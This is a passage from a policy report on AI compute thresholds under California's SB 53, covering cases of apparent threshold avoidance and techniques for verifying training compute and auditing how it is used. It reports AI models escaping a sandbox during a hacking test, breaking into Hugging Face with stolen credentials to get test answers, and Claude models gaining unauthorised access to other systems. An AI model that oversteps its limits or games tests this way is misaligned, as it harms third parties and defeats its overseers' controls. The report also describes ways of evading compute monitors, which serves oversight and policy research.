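However, two regulators agreed with xAI's reading, so it is hard to call the label a false statement. Grid power was coming to Memphis, so some of the turbines may have been temporary. The best evidence would be a 2024 plan showing how long xAI expected to keep each turbine. If xAI planned to run them for years and called them temporary only to start sooner, the case would be nearly as clear as Nvidia's.

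### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

In July 2023 leading AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would publish reports on the capabilities, limits and safety testing of significant new models. The promise covered models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4. It was voluntary, so a company that broke it risked only its reputation.

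Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it both "experimental" and its most intelligent model. Within days anyone with a free account could use it, but Google had not published a model card (its name for a safety and capability report). A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company regarded the release as experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April.

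Labelling the model experimental didn't change the risk, because someone who wanted help with something dangerous could use that version as easily as a final one. A trial with a few hundred testers would have been less risky, since Google could have watched it closely and withdrawn the model easily.

However, the label may not have been why the card was missing. TechCrunch noted that Google had also published no card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available, and that its last card was more than a year old. If Google had been using the label to avoid publishing cards, we would expect it to have published one for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the label didn't apply. It looks more like Google had fallen behind on its reports and then used the label as an explanation.

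OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the safety report it publishes for some models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. OpenAI later said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less capable than o3, which it released two days after GPT-4.1 with a full system card.

Whether this was reasonable depends on how one reads the 2023 promise. The promise covered GPT-4.1 if it set a fixed level, since GPT-4.1 was clearly more powerful than the original GPT-4, but not if "current" meant the best models of April 2025. OpenAI's reading is plausible, and o3 gives it some support, because GPT-4.1 probably added little to the worst harm a user could do with OpenAI's models. But a less capable model can still behave worse. Researchers who trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code soon reported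 that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than the older GPT-4o did after the same training.

How a developer labels a release matters less under California's law. Large developers must publish their transparency reports before deployment, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, and the law makes no exception for experimental releases. But its threshold is an amount of compute, so a developer whose model falls below it can now support the claim "not a frontier model" with a compute figure, when that claim was once a matter of opinion.

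### Claude models below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability and that some were well below the figure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, repeated the figure the same day.

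These models are therefore not frontier models under SB 53, provided Anthropic counted compute as the statute does, including later training. This doesn't exempt the company, because a single model above the threshold brings it under the law, and McCandlish's statement covered only "most" models. But Anthropic would not have to publish a California transparency report for any model below the threshold, however capable.

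McCandlish's explanation is that recent gains have come largely from better algorithms, and that compute tracks capability less closely than outsiders assume. The trend quoted earlier, in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, gives a sense of the scale. The 10<sup>26</sup> figure dates from October 2023, 38 months before the statement. If the trend held throughout, algorithms improved in that time by a factor of:

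2<sup>38/9</sup> ≈ 19

A model that would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2023 would then need about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> now.

Kaplan's figures suggest that reinforcement learning accounts for part of the gain. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on a limit for pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137, so a limit set between those two losses would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o1.

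Kaplan warned that developers could game such a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. Neither statement suggests that Anthropic did so to lower its compute count.

Anthropic's record is also hard to reconcile with avoiding oversight. McCandlish said that the company called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup>. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. The company has also kept publishing system cards. Kaplan's figures include measures of misaligned behaviour from the cards for the recent models Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

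A sceptic could reply that the June proposal placed little burden on Anthropic. In the newsletter *AI #173*, thezvi reviewed the two policy frameworks Anthropic published that month and described the obligations for developers as not ambitious. A company can easily volunteer for light duties, especially if a lower threshold also covers its rivals. Anthropic also kept its compute figures private until December, as most developers do for competitive reasons, so for most of the year California's legislators didn't know how many leading models their threshold missed.

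That criticism concerns the company's openness. Nothing public shows that Anthropic reduced a planned run because of SB 53, so it appears to have stayed below the threshold because its training was efficient and the threshold was outdated. The risk stayed high, but Anthropic did not hide how it labelled the model, and it asked for a stricter threshold.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could hack. The company switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet except for one internal service that fetched software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research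 network to a machine with internet access. They reasoned that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials, among other means.

They carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, without naming OpenAI. OpenAI came forward five days later. It told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

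*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the intrusion didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting a critical safety incident. Lawyers attributed this to the definition of an incident, while McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold.

The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) make the more detailed argument in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They compare the intrusion with the four kinds of incident in the law. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt and the known financial loss was small, so none of the three applies.

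The fourth kind requires no injury, but it has several conditions:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happens outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.
3. It demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the first condition is arguably met. The models broke out of their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but the public record doesn't show whether they tried to hide this from OpenAI. The second is also arguably met, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and apparently never expected an attack on a real company. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. The third condition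 is the hardest to meet, because a small theft of test answers is far from causing mass casualties.

McCandlish's explanation could also be correct. A report is due only if the model was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the incident is of a listed kind. If OpenAI trained both models with less than that, the intrusion did not involve a frontier model, and no report was due however deception is defined. But that depends on OpenAI's compute figures, and McCandlish said in the same statement that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data.

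The state's response fits the lawyers' explanation better. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to recommend how to widen reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", was published on 16 November and proposes that companies report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (2026). That would close the gap that Arnold and Llerena found, but it would not help if the models were below the compute threshold, unless the legislature changed the threshold too. The press release for the report, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), doesn't list a lower compute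 threshold among the main recommendations.

The definition of an incident was therefore probably enough by itself to exclude the intrusion. The compute threshold may also have excluded it, but confirming that would require knowing the two models' training compute. California has more ways to get such facts than it did in July. Its attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued the company in November.

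Neither explanation points to threshold gaming. The models escaped by accident, so OpenAI could not have planned the escape to fit a legal definition. It might have described the escape afterwards in a way that avoided a report, but its public account included the most damaging facts, such as the disabled filters and the unreleased model. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had strong reasons to be candid by then, because Hugging Face had already published its own account.

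The incident does show how a harm-based trigger can hide a pattern. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems through a badly configured test environment. It published them at the end of July. Other leading developers disclosed nothing similar that month, but as KQED points out, this doesn't mean nothing happened. A company that found such a case and didn't disclose it might well have been within the law.

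### How strong is the evidence of intent?

| Rank | Case | Was the risk much the same? | Evidence of deliberate avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia's chips | Yes for the A800 and H800; partly for the H20 | Very strong: Nvidia said it designed them to meet the limits |
| 2 | xAI's turbines | Yes, while they ran | Fairly strong: it used the same exemption at two sites, though regulators agreed with it |
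| 3 | Release labels | Yes for Gemini 2.5 Pro; less clear for GPT-4.1 | Weak to moderate: the labels were convenient, but Google also neglected reports they didn't affect |
| 4 | Claude models below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Yes, as capable models fell outside the rule | Very weak: Anthropic proposed a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models |
| 5 | Hugging Face intrusion | Does not apply, since nobody planned it | None |

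The ranking reflects evidence of intent, not blame. Nvidia is first partly because it was open about its purpose, and a company that hid the same motive would rank lower until someone found its documents. xAI could move up if its early plans showed that it never expected the turbines to be temporary. Anthropic's position is the most likely to change with new evidence, because almost everything known about the size of its training runs comes from two statements made on the same day.

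## How can an outsider check how much compute was used?

Heim and Koessler argue that outsiders can verify training compute if they can see the right records. Otherwise, outsiders have to estimate it. Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but it did not include records that an outsider could check.

Developers often keep a model's size and amount of training data secret, which rules out the estimate from parameters and tokens. Outsiders then use the hardware calculation described earlier, which multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve (utilisation) and the seconds they run. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend part of a run waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

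Suppose a developer trains a model on 35,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is roughly the top speed of an Nvidia H100, and achieves 40% of that. The total is:

35,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

This is just above California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but the 40% utilisation is an assumption. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group compiles its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs. At 30% the total is 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and at 50% it is 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The run exceeds the threshold if utilisation is above about 37%, so an outsider who knew the exact number of chips and the exact dates still couldn't tell whether it did. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> is much easier to judge in this case, because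 the run would exceed it at any utilisation above 4%.

Outsiders rarely know the real utilisation. In one analysis of how training compute has grown, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

A chip's peak speed can be uncertain too, because it depends on the number format used in training. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training it for a week on one chip but did not report the format. According to Epoch AI, this could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

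There is also more than one way to count compute. Developers often repeat some calculations during training because that is quicker than storing the results. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore distinguish the operations that a model's training requires from those the chips actually perform. The usual formula counts six operations per parameter for each token, two of them for making the prediction. A developer that repeats the whole prediction step performs eight, a third more. A run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the first count is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> by the second, so two honest people could disagree about whether it crossed California's threshold.

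### Margins of error for published models

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence labels. Each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The last column shows these ranges for the example above.

| Label | Margin | Typical evidence | Range around 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | The developer reported the compute, or everything needed to calculate it except utilisation | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
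| Likely | Factor of 10 | Another important detail is missing, such as the number format | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses within a credible range | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 3.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

Epoch AI bases a model's confidence label on the least certain of its compute, parameter and data figures, so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than the label suggests. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figures for its hardware and training time come from secondhand reports.

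All three ranges in the table include California's threshold. A speculative estimate would have to exceed about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for its whole range to lie above that threshold. These estimates are useful for following the industry's growth, but they can't show whether a developer stopped 5% below a threshold or went 5% over.

When Epoch AI knows little about the hardware, it sometimes estimates a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method assumes that developers get similar performance from each unit of compute. That makes it a poor way to catch threshold gaming, because it would overestimate the compute used by a distilled model with high scores and a low compute count.

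### Records that narrow the range

A regulator with the power to demand records can replace most of these assumptions with evidence.

| Record | Who holds it | What it helps establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and locations | Chip makers, sellers and data-centre operators | How many chips there were, and of what type | Some chips may have been idle or doing other work |
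| Cloud bills | The cloud provider and its customer | How many chip-hours the developer rented | A developer may own chips or use several providers |
| Power data | The electricity company and the site operator | Whether the chips were busy, and for how long | Power doesn't translate neatly into operations |
| Training logs | The developer | Tokens processed, speed and interruptions | The developer can edit them |
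| Saved copies of the model | The developer | How far training had got at a given time | The developer can leave some out or invent them |

An outsider who knows the number of chip-hours can sometimes rule out that a developer reached a compute threshold, without estimating utilisation. No chip can exceed its peak speed, so a developer that used fewer than about 28 million H100-hours (about 12,900 chips running for 90 days) could not have reached 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with 16-bit numbers. The minimum would be lower for shorter number formats, which the chips process faster.

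Two sources are much better than one, provided the same company doesn't control both. Suppose the developer in the example declares 20,000 chips instead of 35,000, which lowers its reported total to 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates a site's peak power by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs (700 watts for an H100), then by 1.82 for the rest of the server equipment and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. By this method, 20,000 chips would need about 28 megawatts and 35,000 would need about 48. If the electricity company's meter shows 48 megawatts, the developer has to account for the other 15,000 chips.

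The explanation may be innocent. Those chips might have been serving customers, for example, in which case the auditor could ask for that service's records for the same hours. The multipliers are only averages, so a developer who left out 5% of its chips would probably go unnoticed.

A developer could instead report the right number of chips but understate their utilisation. If it reported 30% when the truth was 40%, its total would fall from 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Saved copies of the model can help an outsider check the utilisation. Suppose the model has 400 billion parameters and, according to the logs, processed half a trillion tokens between two copies saved a day apart. That took about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 40% of what 35,000 chips can do in a day. To support the false figure, the developer would have to change the dates or token counts throughout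 the records.

A company that owns its data centre may produce both the usage reports and the training logs. It could alter them to match, so agreement between them proves little. The auditor then needs outside records, such as the electricity company's readings or the chip maker's delivery notes.

### Checking a declared run from its records

Auditors could in principle repeat a whole training run and compare the results, but this would take as much compute as the original. It also wouldn't produce an identical model, because small rounding differences between chips build up. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that need less compute to check whether a developer's records are genuine.

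An early proposal came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model built by DeepMind. It has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip saves a fingerprint, at random moments, of the part of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the training data, the settings and regular copies of the model.
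3. Governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, so that inspectors can choose chips at random.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. For every fingerprint that inspectors find, the developer has to produce a training transcript that leads to it. The inspectors test the transcript by repeating short stretches of the training between saved copies of the model. To protect trade secrets, they would do this on a small set of offline chips that both sides trust.

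Inspectors don't need to open every chip. Suppose 1% of a company's chips took part in a prohibited run, and each had a 95% chance of saving a fingerprint of it during the month. The number of chips that inspectors must check to have a 90% chance of finding at least one fingerprint is:

ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 240

Shavit estimated that catching any run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many AI chips as Shavit assumed, so the same plan would need roughly twice as many inspectors if the chips were equally fast.

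Shavit also anticipated that a developer might report one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random numbers that an inspector can reproduce. Fine-tuning would need an exception because it legitimately starts from a trained model, and the developer would also have to supply the original model's transcript.

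The plan is less precise near the threshold. A fingerprint taken before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped training there. Shavit's calculations therefore cover only runs of at least twice the threshold, though inspectors could compensate by basing their checks on half the legal threshold.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed and tried out the tests for transcripts. They call the general idea proof-of-training-data. One test works because a model briefly memorises the text it has just seen. Each saved copy should therefore predict the latest batch of training data unusually well, and if it doesn't, the developer probably trained it on something else. Choi and colleagues also make the order of the data depend on a hash of the whole data set, so that changing one item reshuffles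 everything. This makes it very hard to construct a false data set afterwards that fits the saved copies.

With a 1% sample of the data, these tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. For the run in the example, that would be about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or a little over a day on the original chips.

The tests caught developers who joined two different runs together or invented the copies in between. They were weaker against developers who train on undeclared extra data, which is how someone would hide compute to stay under a threshold. The memory test can't detect this because the auditor doesn't have the hidden data. Retraining the affected stretch reveals it, but only if the auditor picks that stretch to check. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would escape detection.

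The main experiments trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens, which takes roughly 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The run in the example used about 17 million times as much. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training and nobody can fix its order in advance. This is a serious gap now that reinforcement learning can account for much of a model's compute.

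### What researchers have built and tested since 2025

*SciCheck* (2026) takes a similar approach. The developer commits to its data, design and procedure before training, and the checker repeats a few short stretches of training from saved starting points. With the same starting point and data, the checker's results should match the developer's results apart from small rounding differences.

Other researchers have built systems that create the record during training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working prototype that runs a training job itself and then issues a signed list of the data, settings and resulting model. Anyone with the files can check whether they have changed since. The prototype currently handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images, so it can't train a frontier language model. Its records are more trustworthy than a developer's own only if the developer doesn't control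 the system.

Chips can also provide data about themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes secure features that would measure the size of a workload and how long it ran. The nearest product is Fleet Intelligence, a service for data-centre operators that NVIDIA announced in December 2025 and has since released. NVIDIA says that a small program on each server sends in an inventory of the chips and readings of their condition, and the service checks cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. It can also detect where the chips are. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that operators choose whether to use the service, which limits its value against smugglers. This also limits its value against threshold gaming, since a company with something to hide can leave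 it off.

Shavit proposed a secure chip that would record parts of the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such a chip was one to five years away. Shavit also noted that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can usually defeat its security, so inspectors would still have to look for signs of damage.

Auditors could instead measure the chips from outside, with equipment the operator doesn't control. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of the declared work (answering requests or sitting idle) and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training inserted between the declared tasks, typically within three seconds. It raised one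 false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 35,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 4,000 false alarms an hour, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration data made the monitor miss every instance of one form of hidden training. It also raised no extra alarms that might have warned the auditor.

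An outsider could measure a data centre's power use with one meter for the whole building, which would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting this pattern on simulated data. The method found at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms 1% of the time.

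Of the eight tested ways of hiding training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model this way also took 93 to 267% more compute. A developer hiding a run of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP might therefore need 1.2 to 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would exceed California's threshold. The results are promising, but nobody has yet tested the monitoring method on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

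Either kind of power monitoring could reveal training that an operator hasn't declared, but it doesn't count operations, so auditors would then have to use other records to work out how much compute the training used.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose watching the cables instead. Their device would save a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could later choose some hashes at random and ask the operator for the original data, to check that it matches the declared work. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record with a probability of:

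1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup> ≈ 96%

The number of checks needed depends on the share of traffic that is false, not on the total amount. If only 0.01% were false, the same 3,200 checks would detect it about 27% of the time. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for the device but have not yet built it. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

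### Undeclared runs and the need for a chip inventory

The main limit of these checks is that a developer can prove it trained one model exactly as declared and still have trained another that it didn't mention. To rule that out, an auditor needs to account for all of the developer's chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it never trained a model above a threshold. The developer would verify every workload in its data centres and show that together the workloads used all of the centres' capacity. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one version, auditors calculate the minimum chip-hours the declared work could have needed and compare that with the chip-hours available.

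Uncertainty about utilisation is a problem here too. In the example, 35,000 chips ran for 90 days. Suppose the developer declares a single run of 8.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 30% utilisation, which would fill all 90 days. If auditors think 50% was achievable, the same run could have taken only 54 days, leaving 36 days for a further 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the developer had used that compute to continue training, the model would be over California's threshold. But the developer may just have been inefficient. Auditors could look for evidence in the logs and power data, or compare the developer's utilisation with that of similar runs elsewhere.

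A dishonest developer could also pad its declared work to fill the gap. Baker and colleagues warn that it might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code full of calculations that it never performed. They consider the second method harder to detect than duplicate jobs, which are fairly easy to spot.

Even perfect accounting covers only the data centres that auditors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding hidden sites is the weakest part of proposed international agreements. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, it had traced 15.7 million to their owners. It had identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could find the owners of many of the chips not yet traced to a company,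 leaving about a million with no known owner.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, if the sites use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to detect because one with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

A small hidden site matters more when the threshold is low. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take almost eight years to reach California's 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. To get there sooner, a developer would need a site large enough for satellites to have a good chance of finding it. The same chips could reach the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> in about 290 days. A low threshold therefore requires a much more complete inventory than a high one, as does any rule that has to keep up with more efficient training methods.

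Governments could track new chips fairly easily, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and their essential parts. Shavit proposed following each chip from the factory to its final owner and updating a directory whenever someone resells or scraps it. This would require a lot of record-keeping. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

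Chips already in use are harder to find, and many older ones lack the security features that automatic reporting would need. Inspectors can visit known sites and count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such visits as possible now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. For hidden sites, governments would depend more on sales records, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the measures closest to ready because they need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the hidden run and how loyal those people are.

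A regulator can check companies in its own country more easily than one country can check another. It can demand invoices and question staff under oath, and a large secret data centre would need builders, suppliers and an electricity connection. For California, the more likely problem is a developer that reports all its chips and dates honestly but chooses the most convenient figure for utilisation.

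## How can an auditor check what the compute was used for?

A regulator that knows a company's total compute can enforce a threshold on the size of a training run. A rule about one kind of use is harder to enforce, because the same chips can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. If a rule limited research that makes models more capable, a company could continue all of that research and record part of it as safety work, customer service or idle time. Even a perfect count of the chips wouldn't reveal this relabelling.

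The EU and California set no limits of this kind, but several proposals from 2026 would. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing" AI, which means controlling when companies develop systems above a given level of capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers several options in response. One would require a company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. The think tank IFP suggested a version in which companies would move resources out of automated AI research only if that research passed a set level of risk.

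Epoch AI found that most research compute goes into work other than final training runs, so a limit on capability research would have to cover that work too.

### Dean and Larsen's accounts

To check such a limit, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company account for all its compute, publish the totals by purpose and have an outsider verify them.

The company starts by logging every workload. Each entry gives the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research also include the code and data, while entries for answering requests include the model and the number of tokens. AI agents can start jobs themselves, so a research entry also names the agent that launched the job and any further jobs it set off.

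The company then converts its chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. The conversion rate can greatly change the result. Suppose a company serves customers on 10,000 H20s, the chip Nvidia made for China, and does research on 10,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's processing speed, so by that measure customers get 13% of the compute. But an H20 reads from memory about 1.2 times as fast as an H100, and by that measure customers get 54%. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion rates.

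If an auditor counts chip-hours instead of FLOP, a company can't lower the total by claiming that its chips were less busy than they were. But equal chip-hours can involve unequal amounts of arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final training runs do.

AI systems and human staff next decide whether each workload helps to make models more capable. Capability work includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training better models, and using existing models for any of these. Finally, the company estimates how much compute was idle, such as spare chips, chips that had broken down and new racks not yet in service. Dean and Larsen give an invented result:

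| Category | Example share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | Research and development that makes models more capable |
| Serving customers | 19% | Answering requests through apps and other software |
| Serving customers, then trained on | 2% | Answers that the company later uses to improve its models |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Systems that watch for misuse |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | Research with very little effect on capabilities |
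| Idle | 7% | Chips that are switched off or waiting |

In another of their illustrations, pacing cuts capabilities R&D from 66% of compute to 20% and raises the share for customers to 51%. Outsiders currently have little to compare such figures with. Epoch AI has published a breakdown separating research compute from other compute for only three companies, and its figures for one of them, Anthropic, come from press reports.

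The company would regularly publish the shares of its compute that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random. Dean and Larsen suggest putting all this in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then moving it as soon as possible to financial filings or another channel with real penalties. They expect chief executives and boards would then order their own internal checks, for fear of signing something false.

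A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure, but Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. Two of their main worries are that a company might use compute outside its own accounts and that it might file capability work under another heading. Staff could do either without lying outright, by settling every doubtful case in the company's favour.

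Dean and Larsen estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. Both the warning and the estimate rest on argument, and no company appears to have tried either version. If the 6% is a share of all compute, a company allowed to spend 20% of its compute on capability research could spend 26%, nearly a third more than its limit.

### Why large projects should be sampled more often

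Auditors can't study every workload at a large AI company, so they have to choose which ones to examine. Dean and Larsen propose selecting projects at random, in proportion to the compute they use, so a project with 100 times the chip-hours of another is 100 times as likely to be selected.

Suppose a company has mislabelled a tenth of the compute that it declares harmless. Each draw then has a 90% chance of landing on honestly labelled work. By the same reasoning as for random biosafety audits, the chance that 30 draws include at least one mislabelled workload is:

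1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96%

If auditors recognise only half of the mislabelled workloads they examine, each draw has a 5% chance of exposing one, and the figure becomes:

1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> ≈ 79%

Choosing every project with equal probability would be much less effective. If the company has 1,000 supposedly harmless projects, and ten large ones account for the mislabelled tenth of the compute, thirty equal-probability draws would include at least one of those ten only about 26% of the time. Drawing in proportion to compute also prevents the company from hiding the projects by splitting them. If it broke the ten into a thousand small projects, the small projects would together still use a tenth of the compute, so each draw would be just as likely to pick one of them.

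If all 30 labels in a sample are correct, an auditor can be 95% confident only that no more than about a tenth of the compute was mislabelled, assuming the auditor would recognise every mislabelled case. Frequent reports help by allowing more samples. If 2% of the compute is mislabelled, one sample of 30 has a 45% chance of including some of it, while four such samples over two months have a 91% chance.

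Mislabelling matters more in larger categories. Non-capabilities R&D takes 4% of compute in the first illustration, so a tenth of it is 0.4% of the company's total. Customer service takes 51% in the paced illustration, so a tenth of it is about 5%. Auditors should therefore sample the customer and idle categories as well as the research projects. Idle time is probably the easiest to check, because an idle chip draws much less power than one training a model.

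### Telling training from other uses

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could check some of these labels. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), these companies already record who the customer is, what hardware they reserved and for how long, how much data moved across the network and how much energy the machines used. Some also record how busy each chip was. They don't collect the customer's code or data, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

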